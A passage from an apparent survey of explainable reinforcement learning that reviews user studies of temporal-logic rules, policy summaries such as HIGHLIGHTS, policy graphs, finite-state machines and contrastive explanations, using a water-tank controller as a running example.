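Siu and colleagues had already partly tested the objection that the notation made the rules hard to understand. They showed some rules as formulas, some in indented English and some as decision trees. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although people preferred the English.

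Another possibility is that people need to work with the rules instead of just reading them. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same short title, borrowed active learning from teaching. Participants had to draw three winning runs that obeyed a set of rules before calling it valid, or one losing run that obeyed it before calling it invalid. In one group, software checked that each run obeyed the rules. A control group answered without drawing.

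Fifty-five people completed the experiment, and the analysis left out four who had been asked to think aloud and eight who had given up. The others judged ten cases each:

| Group | Accuracy | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 |
| Drawing runs | 66% ± 16% | 36 |
| Drawing runs, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, and the groups did not differ significantly. This does not show an improvement on the earlier 45%, because participants now chose between two answers instead of three, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy between 60% and 70% unacceptable for most practical uses.

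The groups were small, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of five or ten points. Still, drawing runs roughly doubled the time people spent, and there is a plausible reason it helped so little. When the rules were inadequate, wrong answers came with properly drawn runs more often than right answers did. Someone who finds three winning runs has understood the rules well enough to follow them, but may take the wins as proof that no losing run exists.

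So the evidence has not supported the reply for translation into English, decision trees or a single session of active learning, but it hasn't ruled out other versions. Hurley and colleagues suggest training over several sessions, and software that looks for runs that barely satisfy the rules and shows them to the reviewer. The software seems more promising to me than it may sound, because it would supply the cases that people fail to imagine. One participant managed to imagine such cases unaided, by picturing a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught.

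People do better when the question is narrower. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users choose from drop-down menus to describe the behaviour they want to see, such as a car that starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The software turns the choices into temporal logic and plays matching clips of the controller. Forty people without special training matched queries to clips or descriptions, with four options each time. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of", or from ignoring the condition on what happens between the start and the end. But participants only had to recognise one behaviour, not rule out every bad one.

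In a second study, 13 graduate students looked for the event that made a faulty driving controller change its behaviour. Four of the eight who could ask for clips identified it exactly, compared with one of the five who watched clips selected by a program. The students who could ask for clips also revised their first guess more often (six of eight, compared with one of five), but the groups are too small for either result to be conclusive.

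Similar tools exist for the people who write the rules. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes *STL Debugger*, which generates examples of what a formula permits so that its writer can spot where the formula differs from what they meant. The evidence that the tool is useful is the experience of the team that used it.

### Following the rules during a run

Software can also track the rules and report the status of each one at a given moment. Brindise and Langbort (2023), in *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules*, give every rule one of four statuses: active, satisfied, inactive or violated. The tank's rule about levels above 70% would be inactive until step 7, active at steps 7 and 8, satisfied at step 9 and inactive again at step 10. An operator who wondered at step 8 whether the high level was a problem would see that the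 rule was active but not violated.

Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues apply the method to learned controllers in *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime* (2024). One of them plays Minecraft, where a player has to gather materials to make tools. At step 600 of a run, the method shows that the rule about the stone pickaxe is still active, and that the controller has a stick but no stone. The method also helps during training. In a treasure hunt, a controller had to fetch a key and then open a door. At one early stage, most of its runs reached the key, but only one run in 25 went on to open the door. Twenty rounds of training later, 11 in 25 did. The reward curve alone would not have shown which part of the task was improving.

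The method currently needs the complete run, because whether an "eventually" rule has failed depends on what happens later. If the tank's level never came down, the software would mark the rule as violated from step 7, but an operator at step 7 could not know that. Brindise and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that the method's usefulness to users still needs study. The rules come from people or from a separate analysis of past runs, so a satisfied rule shows that the behaviour met a requirement, but not that the controller acts on anything resembling that rule.

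## Can a few selected moments show how a controller behaves overall?

Someone who has to approve or supervise a controller can't watch every run, and most of each run is uneventful. A *policy summary* is a small set of short clips from many runs that should let a viewer infer how the controller behaves the rest of the time. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) defines the task as choosing k clips of l consecutive steps each. It uses clips instead of single moments because an action often makes little sense without the steps around it.

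### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the controller in a simulator and gives every state an importance score:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum run over all the available actions, so a state is important if the worst action would cost much more than the best. VIPER uses nearly the same quantity to decide which states a decision tree should learn first. Here are two states from the tank run, with a new set of invented Q-values for a reward that only deducts points:

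| State | Shut | Half open | Fully open | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 (58%, high inflow) | −20 | −4 | −1 | −1 − (−20) = 19 |
| Step 9 (57%, low inflow) | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 − (−2) = 1 |

A summary with room for only one of them shows step 5, where the valve opens fully before the level is very high.

The program builds the summary while the simulation runs:

1. It adds states to the summary until there are k of them.
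2. After that, a new state replaces the least important one in the summary if its own score is higher.
3. For each chosen state, the program saves the steps just before and after it as a clip.
4. It then ignores the next few dozen steps, so that clips do not overlap.

Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 steps from 50 simulated games, with a gap of 50 steps. The gap can make the program miss an important state that comes soon after a less important one, but a similar moment may well occur in another game.

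The most important states are often alike, and five clips of the same kind of surge would waste the viewer's time, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state's importance only with that of the most similar state in the summary. Suppose the summary contains steps 5 and 9, and another run produces a surge with an importance of 15. The basic algorithm would drop step 9 and show two surges. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new surge with step 5 and keeps the summary as it is, because step 5 has a higher importance of 19.

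### When the scores mislead

The scores come from the controller's own forecasts. If the tank's controller had never learned that surges cause overflows, it might give step 5 the same Q-values as step 9. It would then leave the valve half open in a surge, and the state would have an importance of only 1, so the summary would probably omit the situation that the controller handles worst. Amir and Amir note that a poorly trained controller may overlook states that people would consider important, and they suggest combining the scores of several controllers.

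The score also depends on the worst action, even if no controller would choose it. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) instead subtracts the second-best Q-value from the best for Ms. Pac-Man, where several of the nine actions are redundant. In the tank example, this gives 3 for step 5 and 0.5 for step 9. But a state with Q-values of −20, −1 and −1 would score zero, even though shutting the valve there would be disastrous.

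Engineers can check such scores in a simulator. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the true criticality of a moment as the expected loss of reward if the controller takes a given number of random actions in a row. Measuring this takes many simulations, so the method relies on scores that are quicker to compute and tend to rise with true criticality. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of decisions with the smallest margin for error contained 47% of the controller's losses. An earlier paper, *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), warns that the relationship between the quicker scores and true criticality is often noisy.

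Even a summary based on perfect Q-values can mislead, because important moments may be rare. Someone who saw only surges would think that the tank's valve is usually fully open. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much the choice of moments matters. They trained three controllers of different ability to play Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, and made summaries in 11 ways. The analysis covered 77 people, who each saw six kinds of summary and rated how capable each controller was and how much help it needed. The table shows how far their comparison of the three controllers was from the truth, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1:

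| Clips in the summary | Ability | Need for help |
|---|---|---|
| Four frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Four infrequent situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Two of each | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each of six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Clips of frequent situations helped people judge the controllers' relative ability correctly, but not which ones needed help. Clips of infrequent situations had the opposite effect. The summary with one clip of every type was the longest of these four, yet it did worse than the balanced one. Half of its clips showed rare situations or moments of uncertainty, which Sequeira and Gervasio think led people to underestimate the controllers.

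### Can viewers pick the better controller?

To test HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir trained three controllers on 200, 400 and 2,000 games of Ms. Pac-Man. The controllers averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched summaries of two controllers at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a 10-cent bonus if they picked the better one. They did this with HIGHLIGHTS summaries, random clips and clips from the start of play.

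The odds of a correct choice (the number of right answers for each wrong one) were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. If half of the viewers chose correctly with random clips, about 70% would do so with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, but this comparison is weak because the best controller took more risks early in the game, which made it look worse in the opening clips than it was.

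A second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The odds of a correct choice were 3.06 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only for the two weakest controllers, which were the hardest pair to tell apart.

All the summaries had the same number of clips of the same length, so the benefit came from the selection and not from extra viewing. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, many people justified their choice between the two weakest controllers by pointing to a clip in which a ghost caught one of them, so they may have learned little else about either controller. People's confidence did not consistently rise with their accuracy. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers find a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

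The advantage over random clips also depends on the task. Septon and colleagues asked people what different controllers prioritised, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. HIGHLIGHTS clips helped participants who watched Ms. Pac-Man but made no significant difference for those who watched a car on a simulated motorway. The researchers suspect that the motorway allows too few kinds of behaviour for the choice of clips to matter.

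### Viewers generalise in different ways

A viewer has to generalise from the clips to situations they don't show, and can do this in more than one way. Suppose someone has seen steps 3 and 5 of the tank run and has to predict the valve's position at a level of 60% with low inflow. They might pick the step with the most similar level, step 5, and predict "fully open". Or they might conclude that the controller opens the valve early only to prevent an overflow, see no such danger here and predict "half open", which is correct.

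Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, wrote programs that generalise in each of these ways. One imitates what the controller did in similar states. The other infers the controller's goal (inverse reinforcement learning) and works out how to reach it. The team also wrote a method for choosing the examples each program sees. For imitation, it repeatedly adds the state that most improves predictions about the remaining ones, and for goal inference, it picks sequences that rule out as many other goals as possible.

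They then showed the summaries to 147 people in one of two settings. In the first, a controller decides which of two drugs to give in a simulated HIV treatment, based on six measurements. In the second, it moves across a grid of coloured squares that carry different rewards. Each person saw one summary and predicted nine actions in states outside it. The table shows how many of the nine the programs and the people got right on average:

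| Setting | Summary selected for | Imitating program | Goal-inferring program | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Imitation | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment | Goal inference | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid | Imitation | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid | Goal inference | 11% | 100% | 37% |

Both programs did far better with a summary selected for their own way of generalising. The evidence for people is mixed. In the HIV setting, 78% of participants said they had looked for similar cases, only one described inferring a goal, and participants did significantly better with the summary selected for imitation. However, that summary may have helped partly because it was more varied, showing 12 separate states instead of four sequences of three.

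On the grid, 27% described inferring a goal and 15% described imitation. The other answers were too vague to classify. The choice of summary made no difference. Those who described inferring a goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. These groups had only 20 and 11 members, and people who had understood the controller may simply have found it easier to describe its goal.

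Lage and colleagues conclude that designers of summaries should consider how viewers will generalise from them. This is difficult when viewers in the same setting generalise differently. With each of the four summaries, people on average predicted fewer than half of the actions correctly, but they did better than random guessing, which would have scored 25% in the HIV setting and 20% on the grid.

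### Showing where two controllers differ

Separate summaries are a poor way to compare two good controllers. Both controllers may consider the same moments important and act identically in them, so that the summaries look alike even if the controllers differ elsewhere. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, search for disagreements instead:

1. One controller runs the system, and at every step the program asks the other what it would do.
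2. If the answers differ, the program lets each controller continue separately for a few steps and records both paths.
3. It returns to the first controller's run and looks for the next disagreement. Later, the two controllers swap roles.
4. It ranks the disagreements by how much the final states of the two paths differ in value, and shows the highest-ranked pairs.

The value of a state is the sum of both controllers' estimates, rescaled so that neither counts for more. Suppose a second valve controller ignores the inflow and leaves the valve half open at step 5. Three steps later, the level is 66% under the first controller and 85% under the second. If the two controllers rate the 66% state 0.8 and 0.7, and the 85% state 0.2 and 0.3, the disagreement's score is the difference between the two values, 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If one car overtakes on the left and another on the right, and they end up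 in the same place, the score is zero.

Amitai and Amir asked 74 people to pick the better of two Frogger controllers. Those who saw moments where the controllers disagreed did significantly better on all three pairs than those who saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each controller. One clip in the best controller's HIGHLIGHTS summary showed the frog hopping between logs, which several people took for indecision. In a second study, 45 people judged which of two driving controllers had more of a certain trait, such as a preference for speed. Showing disagreements had a significant advantage in only one comparison, and that was mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. Showing disagreements also can't reveal a fault that both controllers share, because they act alike when it occurs.

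Engineers often face this comparison when they retrain a controller. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied whether people can tell if an update has made a controller better. Participants watched a controller collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava, and corrected its actions. The program then switched to whichever of several ready-made controllers agreed best with the corrections. This happened five times, and the analysis covered 280 people in four groups:

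- *No demonstration* (69 people): a notice announced the update, which took effect automatically.
- *Same board* (62): the old and new controllers played side by side on the board where the participant had made the corrections.
- *Random board* (76): they played side by side on a board drawn at random.
- *Salient contrast* (73): they played on the board where their scores differed most.

The last three groups could accept or reject each update. When the researchers judged these choices by the controllers' average scores over 18 boards, the salient contrast group chose correctly most often. Its advantage was greatest for harmful updates, with 72.7% correct, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the same board. Many harmful updates evidently looked fine on the board where the participant had made the corrections. For helpful updates judged on that board alone, people who saw the same board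 did better, with 89.8% correct, compared with 77.7% for salient contrast.

Overall satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw the same board gave higher ratings for how well they could see the effect of their feedback, although they were worse at spotting harmful updates.

To find the board with the greatest contrast, the program has to score both controllers on many boards, so it could just report which controller has the higher average score. The clips are more useful when people care about something the score leaves out. The board with the greatest contrast may also be atypical, since an update could help slightly on 17 boards and fail badly on the eighteenth.

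### What makes a good summary?

A summary should have good *coverage*, meaning it includes every kind of situation that matters to its viewer. Amir and Amir suggest looking for the smallest summary that covers the possible states well enough, instead of fixing the number of clips in advance. Saulières describes a method that varies the starting state to get more diverse runs. Coverage is hardest for situations a controller avoids. One of the Frogger controllers had learned to avoid the water and never crossed the river. None of the 11 kinds of summary made this clear, and people thought it needed practice everywhere.

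*Typicality* means that viewers can tell how common each situation is. A balanced selection helps, and so would a caption giving the situation's frequency, such as "3 steps in 10".

The best test of a summary is whether viewers can predict the controller's behaviour in *held-out situations*, which the clips do not show. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) trained a controller to reach a goal, starting from one of four rooms. People watched ten clips, then saw the controller start in another room, where it usually failed, and chose which of three videos showed what it really did. Guessing would have been right 33% of the time. People who saw random clips from the original room were right 4% of the time, and those who saw the moments when the controller was most certain of its action were right 15% of the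 time. Both sets of clips seem to have convinced people that the controller would succeed anywhere.

A third group saw clips in which another program had first led the controller into different parts of the building. This group got 36% right, significantly better than the other groups but barely above chance. Each group had only ten members. In a second task, predicting success or failure, the kind of clip made no significant difference.

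The last criterion is the *viewer's time*. More clips can improve coverage, but people have to watch them and work out the pattern for themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model write a summary from descriptions of 50 runs. Of 192 people, 75.5% preferred the text to a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video. But the text gave them no significant advantage when they had to match a summary to one of three controllers. Text can also contain mistakes that a recording can't. One summary included the claim that the controller frequently checked for walls, but none of the three experts who had watched the controller could confirm this.

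## Can a controller's behaviour be divided into a few regimes?

Clips show what a controller did and leave viewers to find the pattern for themselves. A program can also look for the pattern, by sorting the controller's situations into a few regimes and describing what it does in each. Most methods of this kind have four steps:

1. The program runs the controller, records its states and actions, and groups similar states into clusters.
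2. Where possible, it keeps neighbouring steps of a run in the same cluster.
3. It describes each cluster by a rule or a simple model.
4. It counts how often the controller passes from one cluster to another, and draws the clusters as a graph with an arrow for each transition.

### How many regimes does the tank need?

Someone who looked only at the levels might give the tank three regimes: shut below 40%, half open from 40% to 70%, and fully open above 70%. This summary is right at eight of the ten steps. It is wrong at steps 5 and 6, where a high inflow has already made the controller open the valve fully. A fourth regime, "fully open above 55% when the inflow is high", corrects both mistakes:

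| Situation | Steps | Correct with three regimes | Correct with four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level below 40% | 1, 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Half open at 40% to 70% | 3, 4, 8, 9, 10 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully open early, in a surge | 5, 6 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Level above 70% | 7 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| All | 1 to 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The three-regime summary is always wrong about early openings, but this can't be seen from its average fidelity of 80%. It would be even harder to see in a longer record. If the valve opens early at only 10 steps in 1,000, the same summary has a fidelity of 99%. Another summary might include the surge regime but put the boundary between shut and half open at 42% instead of 40%. If that makes it wrong at 30 of the 1,000 steps, its fidelity is 97%. An engineer who compared the averages would pick the summary that leaves out the surges, though an operator could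 easily tolerate the misplaced boundary.

A summary of regimes therefore needs several checks:

- *Fidelity within each regime and at its boundaries.* Few states lie between 40% and 42%, so a random sample will seldom reveal that the boundary is in the wrong place.
- *Correct transitions.* The three-regime summary has the valve opening fully at step 7, two steps late.
- *Coverage of rare regimes.* If the recorded runs contain no surge, no clustering method can find the surge regime.
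- *Stability.* Suppose a second analysis of the same run puts step 4 with the surge steps instead of the half-open ones. Of the 45 possible pairs of steps, 39 are still either together in both analyses or apart in both, which is an agreement of 87%.
- *Length.* Fidelity usually rises as regimes are added, but people have to read them all.

### Abstract policy graphs

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a graph in which each node is a group of states and each arrow carries a probability. Their program first sorts the recorded states by action. Within each group, it then looks for yes-or-no features that affect V, the return to expect from a state. The importance of a feature is the size of

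(average V if no − average V if yes) × √(share of no × share of yes)

The tank's valve is half open at five steps, and the inflow is high at one of them, step 4. Suppose V is 6 at step 4 and averages 10 at the other four. The importance of a high inflow is then (10 − 6) × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 1.6. If the program's threshold is 1, the program splits the five steps into two groups. The valve is half open in both groups, but the split is useful because a high inflow means the valve may soon open fully.

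The program then counts transitions. After the half-open steps with low inflow (3, 8 and 9; step 10 is left out because the record ends there), the inflow turns high once and stays low twice, so the arrows get probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. To forecast further ahead, the method assumes that the next group depends only on the present one. This assumption loses some information here, because the level is rising at step 3 and falling at steps 8 and 9.

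Topin and Veloso tested the graphs on simulated manufacturing tasks, without human participants. Forecasts of the controller's later actions were consistently correct when nothing in the task was random. When the task involved randomness, forecasts became steadily less accurate for actions further in the future. The graphs stayed fairly small as the tasks grew from 32 possible states to over a billion.

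*ATA* (2025) improves the graph by training the controller in a way that produces larger clusters, and by grouping states so that every state in a cluster calls for the same action. It reports up to 26.63% higher fidelity than the best earlier method, with competitive rewards, and a user study in which people's predictions became 35.7% more accurate on average. The abstract gives no starting value for either figure. If people had predicted 40% of actions correctly before, a 35.7% gain would bring them to about 54% if it is relative, or about 76% if it is in percentage points. Either gain would be useful, but it would apply only to controllers trained this way, not to one that a plant already runs.

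### State machines from networks with memory

Some controllers are recurrent networks, which keep a memory as a list of numbers and update it at every step. A tank controller without an inflow sensor could use its memory to track how fast the level has been rising. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) converts such a network into a *finite-state machine*, which is a fixed set of memory states, each with an action, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and observation. The method trains small networks to compress the memory and the observations into codes made up of −1, 0 and 1, inserts these networks into the controller, and records which codes follow which. A standard algorithm then merges interchangeable states.

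For the game Pong, this reduced 373 states to 3, with 10 different observations and the same perfect score. The next state depended only on the observation, so the machine needed no memory. The machine for Bowling, by contrast, had only one observation, so it played a fixed sequence of actions whatever was on the screen.

The Breakout machines did worse, scoring at most 423 against the original network's 773. Koul and colleagues traced the loss to rare parts of the game. After clearing the first board, for example, the player has to press the fire button to continue, but the machine never pressed it and the game timed out. This one missing action would barely change an average over all the steps.

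A small machine can also be hard to understand. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that the merging algorithm had put quite different moments of a game into the same state, because it preserves the machine's actions without regard to what the moments mean to a person. They went back to the unmerged machine and simplified only the drawing, for example by showing a chain of states that involves no choice as a single arrow. A Bowling machine with 630 states had five decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

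They then deleted the branches at these points one at a time and checked the score. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every choice without lowering the score. The Pong machine had branched into one of three loops at the start of each round because the ball's starting position differed very slightly between odd and even rounds. An attention map highlighted the ball, which could easily have led people to see a strategy in this branching.

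This shows that the choices weren't needed for the score, but the original controller still made them. The games also had no randomness, so a fixed sequence of actions could succeed. On Lunar Lander, which does have randomness, 184 decision points remained in one machine and 230 in another, too many for anyone to keep in mind. The analysis wasn't very stable either. Before pruning, the machine for Space Invaders had 102 decision points with one code length and 35 with another, at the same score.

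### Phases of a running robot

Yasui and colleagues looked for phases in the gait of Half Cheetah. They recorded 5,000 steps of one trained controller, compressed the robot's 17 measurements into two coordinates, and clustered the states into every number of groups from 2 to 20. They chose ten groups because that number made the next group easiest to predict. They measured predictability with conditional entropy, which is 0 when the next group is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely.

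This temporal constraint, as they call it, affects only the number of clusters, not which states are grouped together. The measure also rewards predictable moves between phases as much as staying in one. Of the 622 states in phase 1, 610 led to phase 2 and only 5 to another state in phase 1. No phase followed itself more than 18% of the time, so a typical phase lasts about one step. The phases are therefore more like points in a stride, such as the front leg landing, than regimes the controller stays in for a while.

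The transitions between phases are still informative. The robot usually runs through phases 0 to 5 in order. In phase 5 it is in the air, and from there it returns to phase 0 about half the time and otherwise mostly takes a longer route through phases 6 to 9.

For each phase, Yasui and colleagues fitted an additive model, which predicts the force at each joint by adding up a separate contribution from each measurement. The models explained 61% to 90% of the variation in the controller's actions, and did worst when the front leg hit the ground. An additive model can't represent cases where one measurement matters only in combination with another, such as a high inflow that matters only when the tank is above a certain level.

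When the robot was about to take the longer route, its body's pitching speed contributed more to the joint forces. Yasui and colleagues argue that an average over the whole run would have diluted this effect. They are probably right, for the same reason that 80% fidelity at the tank hides the surge. But the comparison doesn't prove that the pitching speed determines the route. To test that, someone would have to change the speed in the simulator and see which phase follows. The study had no human participants, so we don't know whether the phases help anyone predict the robot's next move.

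### Choosing how much to explain

An operator puzzled by step 5 doesn't need the whole graph. XCF, the framework by Yin and colleagues, can explain a controller at four scales: one state, its neighbourhood, a larger operating region where the controller behaves similarly, or the whole controller. For the tank, these could be step 5, levels near 58% during a surge, all surges, and the complete rule.

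The explanations use fuzzy rules, so a state can belong partly to several rules, and the output is a weighted average of those rules' outputs. Suppose a level of 40% belongs equally to "low" (shut) and "moderate" (half open). The rules then give an opening of 25%, which the tank's controller never uses. This blending suits a controller whose actions change gradually, but it blurs a sharp switch just where an operator needs to know what will happen.

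XCF explains a neighbourhood by first fitting rules to the controller's actions near the chosen state. It then adds examples from the full range of states, because a run that starts in the neighbourhood will soon leave it. Finally, it runs the system from the chosen state under the rules and under the controller, and adjusts the rules to bring the two trajectories closer together. This catches small errors that build up over a run. Yin and colleagues demonstrate the framework on a pendulum and a wheeled robot that avoids obstacles. Their user experiments were simulated, so the results can't show whether people would choose a suitable scope.

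### Letting the graph take control

Engineers can test a policy graph by building a controller from it and comparing that controller with the original. In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method*, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao did this for pole balancing. They described each state with ten statements, such as "the pole is falling to the left", and recorded 2,000 runs of a trained network. The new controller looks up the current state's description in the graph and takes the action the network took most often there.

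At first the graph's controller dropped the pole in many runs. The ten statements could not describe a pole that leans to one side but is held steady by the moving cart. Climent and colleagues added two statements for this case, and the controller then succeeded in 78.16% of runs, compared with 78.65% for the networks. Readers of the original explanations might well have found them sensible without noticing that this case was missing.

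The two controllers had nearly equal success rates but behaved differently. Across individual runs, the correlation between their cart movements was only 0.26, and between their pole movements it was 0.55. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph describes the general strategy but may not explain every run precisely. For networks with less training, the graph-based controller succeeded more often than the original, so it must have left out some of the original's mistakes.

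In another test, either the network or the graph was picked at random to act at each step. This mixture succeeded in 72.95% of runs, compared with 5.54% when random actions replaced the graph's. The graph's actions are evidently compatible with the network's, even where the two differ.

### The whole policy, or only what is different?

Suppose the tank's operators are used to an older controller that follows the three regimes based on level. An engineer could describe the new one in a sentence: "It does the same as the old one, except that it opens the valve fully above 55% when the inflow is high." This *contrastive* explanation is short, and the difference it describes is the regime that an average would hide.

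*Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2022) shows how to produce such descriptions automatically. The program looks for states in which the two policies are likely to act differently and end up in different next states. It trains a rule-based classifier to describe the regions containing these states, and estimates how the difference affects outcomes that users care about. At the tank, the region would be a level of 55% to 70% with high inflow. The team can also keep the description short by limiting how far a new policy may depart from the old one.

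Contrastive explanations did not do well in the user study in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022). Participants used decision trees to predict an agent's moves in a maze. In a complete tree, every branch ended in an action. In a contrastive tree, some branches ended in "same as Alice". Alice was a simple policy that participants had memorised: move up in one half of the maze, move down in the other, and stay put if blocked. Every participant used both types of tree. Small trees had four or five endings, and large ones had nine or ten.

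| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct (complete) | Correct (contrastive) | Significant advantage of the complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | Rated easier |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | None |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Faster, rated easier |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Faster |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant, and the contrastive trees had no significant advantage on any measure. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that keeping Alice's policy in mind took extra effort. They recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions, so the remaining participants were probably better than average at reading such trees.

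The result may not apply to control rooms. Participants had only just learned Alice's policy, whereas an operator may have worked with the old controller for years. Even the large complete trees fitted on a screen, and Narayanan and colleagues expect contrastive explanations to do relatively better when the complete tree is much larger. The one-sentence description of the tank has only one exception, so it is much simpler than a tree that refers to another policy at several of its endings.

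### Summaries for a team of controllers

When several controllers work together, a separate graph for each can hide how they cooperate. Suppose one robot puts out a fire, another clears a doorway, and then both carry out a victim. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) draws one diagram for the whole team. Each node is a task with the robots that complete it, and an arrow means that one task has to come before another. Arrows would lead from the fire and the doorway to the rescue, but no arrow would connect the fire and the doorway, because the robots' records don't show which came first.

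In a simulated rescue mission with nine robots and seven tasks, a diagram of one run had 8 nodes, while the separate policy graphs, which covered 100 runs, had 534 in total. The diagram was smaller partly because it covered only one run. All 100 runs produced different diagrams, so one diagram doesn't reliably show what the team might do next time.

In the user study, participants therefore saw the three most frequent plans with their probabilities. Each of the 20 participants answered six questions with these team summaries and six with separate graphs. The questions were about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and which tasks had to come first. Participants got an average of 4.25 of the six right with the team summaries and 3.1 with the graphs, a significant difference, and took about the same time with both. Of the seven qualities they scored, they rated the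 team summaries significantly higher only for completeness.

The format may account for part of the gain. The team summaries were a table of robots and tasks and a list of ordering rules, while the separate graphs looked like flowcharts. Readers could answer several of the questions almost directly from the table or the list. A fairer test of the content would also present the separate graphs as tables and lists, and include questions about what the robots will do in a situation that neither summary shows.

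## Which kind of explanation does best when they are tested side by side?

Researchers usually compare a new explanation with no explanation or with an older method of the same kind. A few have given people different kinds of explanation for the same task. No kind did best in every study, and differences between the tasks often explain why.

### Guessing what a controller is after

Towers and colleagues trained four controllers to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, and a third for every moment it stayed alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so it tried to get caught.

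The researchers recruited 100 people online, showed them moments from the game with explanations, and asked which of the four goals the controller was pursuing. Each participant answered four questions for each type of explanation. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Kind | What people saw | Correct | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past moment | Example | A video of what the controller did after a similar moment | 53.0% | 3.56 |
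| Expected rewards | Account over time | A chart of the rewards expected at each of the next 40 steps, with a summary in words | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | Baseline | A sentence naming the controller's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | Attribution | The parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People clearly did best with the example clips. Forty-four people got at least three of their four answers right with the clips, but only five did with saliency maps, which is the number expected from guessing.

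People using the chart from Temporal Reward Decomposition did better than guessing overall, but almost entirely because they were right 50.5% of the time about the controller that tried to get caught. That controller was the only one with negative rewards. Accuracy was about 30% for the other three goals, which people could tell apart only by the size and timing of the rewards. So most participants seem to have used the sign of the rewards but made little use of the timing, which is the information the method adds.

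People who read only the next action did best on the controller that tried to survive, with 46.5% correct. But they answered "survive" to 36% of all questions, so they did well partly because they favoured that answer. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suspect that people and the network disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a given goal.

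The clips had an advantage because a video of a controller chasing ghosts largely reveals that its goal is to catch them. Nobody saw a random clip of the same controller, so the study can't show whether starting the clip at a similar moment made a difference. Even with the clips, people mistook the dot-eating controller for the ghost-eating one slightly more often than they identified it correctly (46 answers to 41). Towers had also helped to develop both of the methods that did best.

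### Opinions are a poor substitute

People's ratings of ease, like their ratings of understanding, did not correlate with their accuracy. As the table shows, they felt they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the clips, though it barely helped them. The reward chart came second in accuracy but received the lowest ratings.

People's confidence was hardly more informative. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, reports a correlation of 0.159 between people's average confidence and their accuracy, which would account for about 2.5% of the variance in accuracy. Confidence was somewhat informative when people had the clips: they were right 60.3% of the time when very confident and 31.2% when unconfident. With the sentence about the next action, very confident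 answers were right only 20.8% of the time.

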